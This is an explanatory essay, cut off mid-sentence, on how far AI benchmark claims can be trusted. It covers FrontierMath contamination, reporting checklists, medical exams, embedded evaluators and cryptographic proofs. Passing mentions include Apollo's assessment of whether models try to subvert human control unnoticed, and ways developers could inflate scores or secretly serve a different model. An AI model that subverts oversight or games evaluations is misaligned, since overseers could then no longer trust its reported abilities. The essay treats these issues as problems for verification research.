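A company that owns a secret benchmark can study questions that its rivals can't see. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many people assumed that no AI company had access to it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems, while other models solved less than 2%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

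In January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI then gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still finalizing those 50, and OpenAI would get only the questions.

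Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented the institute from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get that in writing. Others objected that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

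Lucky selection can't explain o3's lead. OpenAI's tests may have used an early set of 180 problems. If so, the best-of-$N$ formula shows that publishing the best of ten equally good versions would add at most about 5 points to a score of 25%. Repeated testing could still have helped OpenAI find real improvements sooner than its rivals.

Later tests gave some evidence against simple memorization. OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, but Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. If o3-mini had memorized the solutions, it would probably have done well in both tests. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might be higher because it used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems.

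The 50 withheld solutions were meant to provide a cleaner check. Search Engine Journal reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the institute would choose these problems at random from a larger new set. Random selection avoids favoring unusually hard or easy problems. But with only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the set could expose wholesale memorization but not a small advantage.

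Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding on the benchmark's pages, but the June 2026 update states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* states that a newer benchmark of unsolved problems was funded by Schmidt Sciences instead. These problems have no known solutions that could leak, and *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check. This approach would be hard to copy in medicine, because no program can check whether an untested treatment plan would work.

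### Clean tests can still miss the point

The test in the Oxford trial was uncontaminated but still misleading. Doctors wrote its ten scenarios for the study, so the models could hardly have memorized them. Working alone, the models almost always named a relevant condition, but people using them usually didn't. Hiding the scenarios or replacing them every week wouldn't have narrowed the gap between those two results.

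LiveMedBench has a similar limitation. Each case has one main theme, which is asking for missing information in only 4.5% of cases and recognizing emergencies in another 3.3%. The first skill was important in the Oxford trial, and the second was central to the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Even if every case were new to it, a model could do much better on the other 92% without improving at either skill.

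## What a trustworthy performance report contains

Meta's model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the exam benchmark MMLU, 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the evaluation harness, the software that sends questions to a model and scores its replies. Even with cleaner questions, readers would have needed to know how each team ran the test to make sense of the two scores.

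Researchers have proposed formats for recording such details since 2019. The formats overlap a great deal and differ mainly in what each leaves out.

### From model cards to shared databases

In 2019, when most models did a single task, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. Among other early formats, datasheets cover datasets, FactSheets cover AI services, and BenchmarkCards cover benchmarks.

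Dhar and colleagues propose a card that briefly summarizes one model's results, and they fill in example cards using published reports. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 11 capability scores, six of them without a metric, and no safety tests.

Some later standards are for people who build benchmarks. BetterBench (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) has 46 criteria that follow a benchmark from design to retirement. Bean and colleagues concentrate on construct validity. Their review of 445 benchmarks ends with eight recommendations, which they break down into 27 checklist items:

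1. Define the ability, including what the definition excludes.
2. Measure only that ability. A strict answer format, for example, shouldn't cost a model marks in a test of reasoning.
3. Choose representative items, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused questions, and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it, keeping a held-out set and checking whether the source material appears in common training data.
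6. Justify the number of items and give the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyze the errors, and check whether they have causes unrelated to the ability.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability, with reference to real uses.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. They conclude that it is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that its makers should explain how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. They also recommend adding held-out problems and an error analysis.

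STREAM is a set of criteria for model reports, the long documents (also called system cards) that companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the criteria, published in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts. Version 1 has 28 criteria and covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. But little in the criteria is specific to weapons, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending them to other fields would be easy.

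*Every Eval Ever* is a shared file format with a public database. Each record covers one run of a test and lists who ran it, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means. It can also include the model's answer to every question. The database accepts incomplete and conflicting records, so it can hold both LLaMA scores and list the different harnesses that produced them.

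*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EvalCards, combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its website flags missing settings, scores that only one party has reported, and disagreements between parties. Researchers can see the missing fields by name, while policymakers get a plain-language sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented the prompt.

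In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks and on analyzing and reporting the results. The draft doesn't cover trials in which people use a model.

Medicine has separate guidelines for different kinds of study. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical research on language models, and the study's design determines which apply. CHART (2025) has 12 items and 39 subitems for studies of chatbots that give health advice. MedCheck, the checklist that Chen and colleagues used to audit 56 medical benchmarks, has 46 criteria. Bean and colleagues' list has no close equivalent for some of these, such as whether medical experts helped build the benchmark and whether it tests a model's ability to express uncertainty. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT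 Health would fall under CHART, Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison of fourteen models under TRIPOD-LLM, and MedQA under MedCheck.

### Nine questions for the reader of a score

Someone deciding whether to rely on a score needs answers to nine questions. The last column of the table names the standards with the most specific requirements among those described above.

| Question | What the report should state | Most specific requirements |
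|---|---|---|
| Which system, and when? | Exact version, test date, active safety filters | STREAM, CHART |
| Which items? | Number, source and method of selection | Bean and colleagues |
| Had the model seen them? | Contamination tests, results on held-out items | Bean and colleagues, MedCheck |
| Which settings and how many attempts? | Prompt, temperature, output limit, tools, number of runs | STREAM, Every Eval Ever |
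| Who or what graded the answers? | Origin of the answer key, any judge's agreement with people | STREAM |
| How uncertain is the score? | Interval, and what kind of variation it covers | Bean and colleagues, STREAM |
| Compared with whom? | Who the people were and how their test differed | STREAM |
| Which failures, and how severe? | Types of error, with dangerous ones counted separately | Bean and colleagues (types only) |
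| What use does the result support? | The conclusion, and what result would have changed it | STREAM |

STREAM appears in most rows, but none of its 28 criteria covers contamination, so a company could satisfy all of them with a test that its model had memorized. Bean and colleagues cover contamination but not the model's version, because benchmark developers can't know which models others will test.

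Small differences in settings can change a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of a test on troubleshooting in virology laboratories in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When the test's makers later required the models to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and the makers hadn't yet published their recommended method. But a reader would have had to know that the easier version might hide an improvement.

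An average can also hide a fault in the testing software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results, question by question, with official records from HELM, a widely used evaluation harness. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, each scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced real answers and got some right. A reader who saw only the official average would have concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task.

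Comparisons with people need as much detail as the score itself. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts on the same six tests. Gemini outscored the experts on three and roughly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had answered questions in a harder format, which may explain some or all of Gemini's advantage there. STREAM requires a report to describe such differences.

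Severity gets the least attention in the general standards, although it matters most in medicine. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 weighted grading criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Five scenarios chosen for their difficulty can't give a general failure rate, but they show how much a total can hide. Suppose a rubric has 40 minor criteria and 10 essential ones, all worth one point. A model that meets 85% of the minor criteria and 40% of the essential ones scores

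$$\frac{0.85 \times 40 + 0.40 \times 10}{50} = 76\%$$

and would look competent. Giving the essential criteria more weight would lower the score, but enough minor points could still make up for a fatal mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend a cap, so that a serious failure limits the total however well the model does otherwise.

The question about use is the easiest for companies to answer too generously. STREAM requires them to state what result would have shown their conclusion was wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. Before testing a triage tool, a hospital could similarly write down how many missed emergencies would rule it out.

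### A full report of "94.7% on MedQA"

Nananukul and Kejriwal published enough data to answer many of these questions about the best MedQA score they reported, 94.7%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both got that score, so the number alone doesn't identify the model. The table uses Qwen's result.

| Question | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Qwen 3.7 Plus, released June 2026; run on September 23, 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models | Size of the model |
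| Items | All 1,273 English test questions, with four options each | How well they represent any clinic's patients |
| Exposure | Questions public for years; Qwen reconstructed 30.3% of them from the choices alone | Whether Qwen trained on them |
| Settings and attempts | Same prompt for every model, temperature 0, one answer per question | How much the score varies between runs |
| Grading | Comparison of the chosen letter with the answer key | Exact number of wrong keys |
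| Uncertainty | 93.3% to 95.8% | Error from contamination or wrong keys |
| Comparison | Thirteen other models; pass mark of 60%; expert figure of 87% | How doctors would do under the same conditions |
| Failures | 68 wrong answers, 12 of them on questions that all twelve main models missed | How many of the 68 could harm a patient |
| Use | Choosing among given answers to exam questions | Advising patients or doctors |

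Some details are harder to find than the table suggests. The paper omits Qwen's reasoning effort and the limit on its answer length, but the researchers' public archive includes the settings for each request. They also saved the models' answers, so anyone can still check the calculations if a company changes or withdraws a model without notice and a later run might give a different score.

A press release could fit the essentials into a paragraph:

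> Qwen 3.7 Plus matched the answer key on 1,205 of MedQA's 1,273 English test questions (94.7%, 95% interval 93.3% to 95.8%) on September 23, 2026. It answered each question once, at temperature 0. The questions have been public for years, and the model may have trained on them. GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score. When the models weren't given the answer choices, an LLM judge marked 70.2% of Qwen's answers and 76.5% of Luna's as correct. We don't know how serious Qwen's 68 mistakes were, and the score doesn't measure how well Qwen advises patients.

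The scores without answer choices are the most informative addition, because they separate two models that were tied. Luna leads by 6.3 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb a gap of about 2.4 would be significant here. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the lead, since Luna used about a quarter as many tokens per question as Qwen across the three benchmarks in that test. Which model is cheaper also depends on the format. A thousand correct answers cost $2.18 from Qwen and $3.29 from Luna with the choices, but $3.36 from Qwen and $2.24 from Luna without them. A buyer who wants a system that answers in its own words would therefore have reason to prefer Luna, and couldn't have learned this from the headline score.

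Different people would have to fill the remaining gaps. Alibaba could check whether MedQA is in its training data. Anyone could measure how much the score varies between runs. Physicians could rate how dangerous the 68 wrong answers would be, which is much less work than reviewing the whole benchmark.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also recommend reporting a separate score for questions released after a model's training cutoff. They couldn't do this for Qwen because all four of their benchmarks are older than the model, and better documentation wouldn't make it possible to calculate that score from MedQA.

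### How often reports answer the questions

Reuel and colleagues applied their flags to 101,955 published results. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and the output limit for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' records contained none of these basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

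These figures describe only what the database contains, and a developer may have disclosed the temperature in a document that nobody transcribed. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 reporting formats equally, they found temperature in 23% of records, so a few large sources with sparse records probably lower the overall rate.

The same problem also affects Reuel and colleagues' headline result that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. The database had matching descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. If the other 424 scored lower, as seems likely, the median benchmark is one of them, and its makers may have documented it thoroughly elsewhere.

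Independent confirmation is rare in these records, where only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreement on small benchmarks. Different settings may explain much of the rest, but readers often can't check because so many settings are missing.

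Reed and colleagues' audit is more convincing because they read whole reports instead of database fields. They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Two analysts usually judged each test independently, and the companies had a chance to object. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the company had prompted the model, or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion.

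Individual reports did worse than this combined record. For each report's best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, the o3 report 11 of 20, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues had chosen companies with relatively detailed reports, so the industry was probably further behind. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and don't show what the companies publish now.

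Chen and colleagues found that 31 of 56 medical benchmarks had no clear audit of their data or review by experts, and that 19 measured only one quality, such as accuracy. A hospital can't get the missing information by asking the developer for a better report, because nobody collected it.

None of these audits shows that a checklist improves reports, because they measured what was missing at one time and didn't compare reports from before and after the adoption of a standard. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, as an encouraging precedent. But a medical journal can refuse a paper that ignores CONSORT, while a company can publish its own model report without a journal's approval.

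Researchers could test STREAM's effect by repeating Reed and colleagues' audit on the same companies' newer reports. Reporting might have improved for other reasons, so they should also check the sections on cybersecurity, which version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover. If the chemical and biological sections improved much more, STREAM would be a likely cause.

### Objections to longer reports

Companies write model reports under commercial deadlines, and every extra requirement takes time, but many of the missing details take almost no time to supply. A developer already knows which model version it tested and how many times it ran each test, and STREAM comes with a three-page template.

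Extra tests needn't be expensive either. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to run twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions. Running the models without the answer choices cost another $18.85, and the LLM judge cost about $105 across the whole study. Four more multiple-choice runs of Qwen would cost about $24 and show how much its score varies.

The objection is stronger for tests that need physicians or for agents that work for hours. Even then, publishing complete results saves others from repeating the work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents and human graders.

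A team can satisfy a checklist without making its test any better. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. For example, a report could meet the requirement for a human comparison by giving MedQA's expert figure of 87%, although that figure is only a rough marker.

A yes to "Did you test for contamination?" can hide a weak check, but asking for the method, the result and the number of items tested would expose it. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for every item skipped. A total score is best avoided, because a report could meet 27 of 28 criteria and leave out the one that mattered. Reuel and colleagues do calculate a completeness score for each benchmark, but they also show readers what is missing. They set no pass mark, because they want to make omissions visible rather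 than enforce a standard.

No checklist can reveal results that a developer never mentions. If a company tried ten variants and reported only one, an honest description of that one would still mislead readers. Registering the test plan beforehand would help, since readers could compare it with what the company published. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the database, as expected for a new field.

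The more test questions and answers a report contains, the sooner they will turn up in other developers' training data. Reed and colleagues argue that a single sample question would show readers what a private benchmark is like while keeping nearly all of it secret. If even one question is too sensitive, a company can black out parts of it. STREAM also allows developers to withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them and the report includes a statement from that body. The same arrangement could protect the answer key of a private medical benchmark.

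Question-by-question results are the most useful part of a shared record, but they could also reveal the most about a private test. A paired comparison of two models doesn't need the text of the questions, however. It needs only a number for each question and a mark showing whether each model got it right. If the makers of a private test published these marks for every model, outsiders could calculate whether one model's lead was significant, though they still couldn't check whether the answer key was right. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld question text for a different reason. They had no right to republish it, so they used question numbers alone to identify the five MedBullets questions that every main model missed.

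## Who checks performance claims

A company can fill in every field of a reporting standard and still publish a false score. The simplest protection is for someone outside the company to rerun the test.

### Running the test again

Re-testing is cheap when the benchmark is public and the company sells access to the model. Repeating Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedQA test of Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, would cost roughly $2.50. By Wang's rule of thumb, the repeat score would rarely fall more than 1.2 points below the published one by chance.

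A lower score doesn't prove the company lied. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3-mini may have been so much higher than Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better software or more computing power. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (its parameters), which most companies keep private. Evaluators who test only the model can also miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That effect matters to a customer such as a hospital, which buys the whole product, including its search tool and hidden instructions.

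Companies also change hosted models without renaming them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But all 500 numbers were prime, and Narayanan and Kapoor showed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the newer version had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" to "composite". When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers, accuracy fell less, from 84% to 51%. The model's behavior had changed, but the first figures greatly exaggerated its loss of ability.

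Outsiders can guard against such changes by requesting a dated version of the model and saving its answers. This works only while the company keeps that version running. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat Mount Sinai's test on the model that ChatGPT Health used in January 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People outside a developer can't answer some questions, such as whether MedQA is in a model's training data. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

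Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access. On November 16, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the five arrangements.

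| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Agreed categories of sensitive information, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
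| Limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for their work, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

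NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo's access may be too narrow to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

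The Anthropic arrangement has already led to scrutiny of one claim about what AI can do. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, but it gave a different impression from the evidence, and only somebody with inside access could have noticed.

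Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the agreed categories in its October announcement. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

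*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. METR has corrected Anthropic's public wording, which is some evidence that it can disagree with the company, but the disagreement was mild.

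None of these arrangements was set up to check ordinary benchmark scores. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards". Outside groups have tested capabilities before. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* mentions that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes people. But no published scope includes checking a HealthBench or MedQA score.

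This is a missed opportunity, because scores are easier to check than most of what the evaluators examine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardized, cleanly verifiable claims about risk. A performance claim like "94.7% on MedQA" is both standardized and cleanly verifiable. OpenAI's assessors can get access to training data where their work requires it, so one of them could search it for test questions if the agreement included that task. The search would miss many paraphrases, but it would give better evidence than detection methods that work without access to the data.

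### Proving which model earned a score

Cryptography offers a check that doesn't depend on trusting an evaluator. A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that a private model earned a stated score:

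1. The developer fixes the model's weights $W$ and publishes their hash $H(W)$, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed.
2. A program translates the model's calculations into a form suitable for proofs. It produces a proving key for the developer and a verification key for everyone else.
3. The developer runs the model on each test question $x_i$, gets the answer $y_i$, and generates a proof $\pi_i$ that a model with the fingerprint $H(W)$ turns $x_i$ into $y_i$.
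4. Anyone can check the proofs with the verification key and count how many answers match the answer key. If the developer wants to keep the answers secret, a further proof can reveal only the total.
5. A customer who later doubts which model wrote a reply can demand a proof for that reply. The fingerprint has to match the one attached to the score.

The last step protects customers from a provider that advertises one model and quietly serves a cheaper one. Checking every reply would be expensive, but random challenges can work. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model in a share $s$ of replies, the chance that $k$ random challenges catch at least one is

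$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If a provider made substitutions in 5% of replies, 60 challenges would detect this about 95% of the time, assuming the provider can't predict which replies customers will challenge.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models. For a network that reads handwritten digits, all the proofs and the verification key together took up less than 100 megabytes. Their language model, which was in the style of GPT-2 (2019), needed a separate proof for every token.

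The technique now works on much larger models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from universities and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The measurements come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

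| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparation, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Speed of proving, on one H100 GPU | 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds |
| Computing cost compared with normal use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proving a benchmark run is manageable. If each of MedQA's 1,273 questions took 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove the whole run in about 3.3 hours. The proofs would fill 24 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about six hours. Proving every reply to millions of customers would be much less practical at 72 times the normal computation, which makes random challenges attractive.

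The version of Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena wasn't the one it released. If Meta had attached a fingerprint and proofs to the answers voters saw, anyone could have checked them against the released model and found the mismatch at once.

FlashProve proves its protocol's security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It warns, however, that the paper, the Lean version and the running code are not guaranteed to match, so someone still has to check that by hand.

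### Running a private test on a private model

South and colleagues' basic method assumes that the test questions are public. If a hospital wants to keep its test secret, sending the questions to the developer risks a leak, and the developer won't hand over the model. Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both the questions and the model. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read.

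*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how an audit would work. The enclave starts from published software, and its chip signs a statement of which software is running. The developer and the auditor check this statement, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a record linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading code. The record goes into a public log, and users can later check that they are using the model that was tested.

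The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model fifty times smaller than Maverick, with its weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a sample of MMLU questions, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. A developer that had only the compressed copy audited would therefore publish the score of a slightly different model.

Schnabl and colleagues' prices make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave. They report the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. A MedQA-sized test of 1.3 million tokens would still cost only about $76 in the enclave. Speed is the bigger obstacle, because at 1.84 tokens per second the test would take more than eight days on one machine.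 The team expects GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. An audit could run on hardware from several makers so that users don't have to trust any one maker for the result, but a flaw in any maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

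Both techniques prove that a particular model produced particular answers, but they don't show what the model was trained on. A developer could train a model on all of MedQA, publish its fingerprint and generate a valid proof of its inflated score. The developer could also test ten models and publish a proof only for the best. Requiring developers to register every model's fingerprint before the test and account for all of them afterward would expose that selection. Researchers are working on proofs of how a model was trained, but even a proof that no MedQA question appears word for word in the training data wouldn't rule out paraphrases.

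A proof also cannot correct a flawed benchmark. If the benchmark marks right answers as wrong, the proof certifies that the model received the resulting incorrect score. An enclave makes such errors harder to find because it releases only the overall result. For example, a signed score would not have revealed FrontierMath's faulty problems.

### What the law requires

Some laws that mention AI testing punish false advertising or require evidence that a medical product works. Others require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon.

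| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies that advertise in the US | Evidence for factual claims before making them |
| US medical device law | Makers of software intended for diagnosis or treatment, with exemptions | For many devices, evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device, before sale |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of software with a medical purpose | A clinical evaluation, and for most diagnostic software an independent review |
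| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models such as GPT or Claude | Technical documentation, including test results, for regulators on request |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | Large developers of the most advanced models | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents |

**False accuracy claims.** In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Workado of overstating the accuracy of its detector of AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing on general text had found 53%, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. State attorneys general have similar powers, which Texas used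 against Pieces Technologies.

The same law could apply to a medical chatbot. A true statement can be deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, so a company that used an accurate MedQA score to imply that patients could rely on the chatbot's advice might be at risk of breaking the law. But regulators usually act after the product is on sale, and companies don't have to publish their evidence.

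In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to its intended use, which it judges largely from what the maker claims. A general chatbot isn't automatically a medical device because it can answer medical questions. OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally as well as practically, but it doesn't settle how the product is intended to be used if the company's other claims contradict it.

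A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation. To qualify, it must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must let the doctor review the basis for each recommendation so that the doctor doesn't rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption for some tools that offer a single recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. It also doesn't depend on accuracy, so the developer of an exempt tool doesn't have to show the FDA how often the tool is right.

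The European Union also regulates a product according to the purpose its maker states, including in advertising. A company that presents its software as a diagnostic tool needs clinical evidence, though not always from a new trial. The Medical Device Regulation forbids misleading claims about performance. The AI Act adds duties for medical devices that need an independent review. These duties were due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

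The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks. The rules don't require developers to prove that their models give good medical advice. They do require developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains they drew on most heavily, which could help with contamination. A reader might learn that a model was trained on an exam-preparation site, but not which of the site's questions were in the training data.

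**State laws.** California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws make it riskier for a developer to misdescribe its safety practices. California's, for example, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An inflated medical exam score has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its safety framework and never examine its medical claims.

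Other state laws deal with health directly but still don't set a standard of accuracy. California prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a medical license. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, regardless of its test results. Utah lets companies try out AI prescribing under staged review by physicians.

### Should companies have to run trials first?

None of the laws described here requires a general chatbot to pass a trial with human users before it answers health questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend systematic testing with users before public release in healthcare. Their Oxford trial is the best argument for it, because neither MedQA scores nor simulated patients predicted how badly people would do with the models. The developer profits from the release while patients bear the risk of a mistake, which is also why drug companies have to run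 trials.

A trial like the Oxford team's would be a small expense for a company that trains leading models. The team recruited participants in about two months and paid them less than £3,000 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. A trial needs about 390 independent responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in correct decisions from 43% to 53%.

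Showing an effect on health is much harder. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without a tool and 1.5% with it. The number of patients needed in each group is

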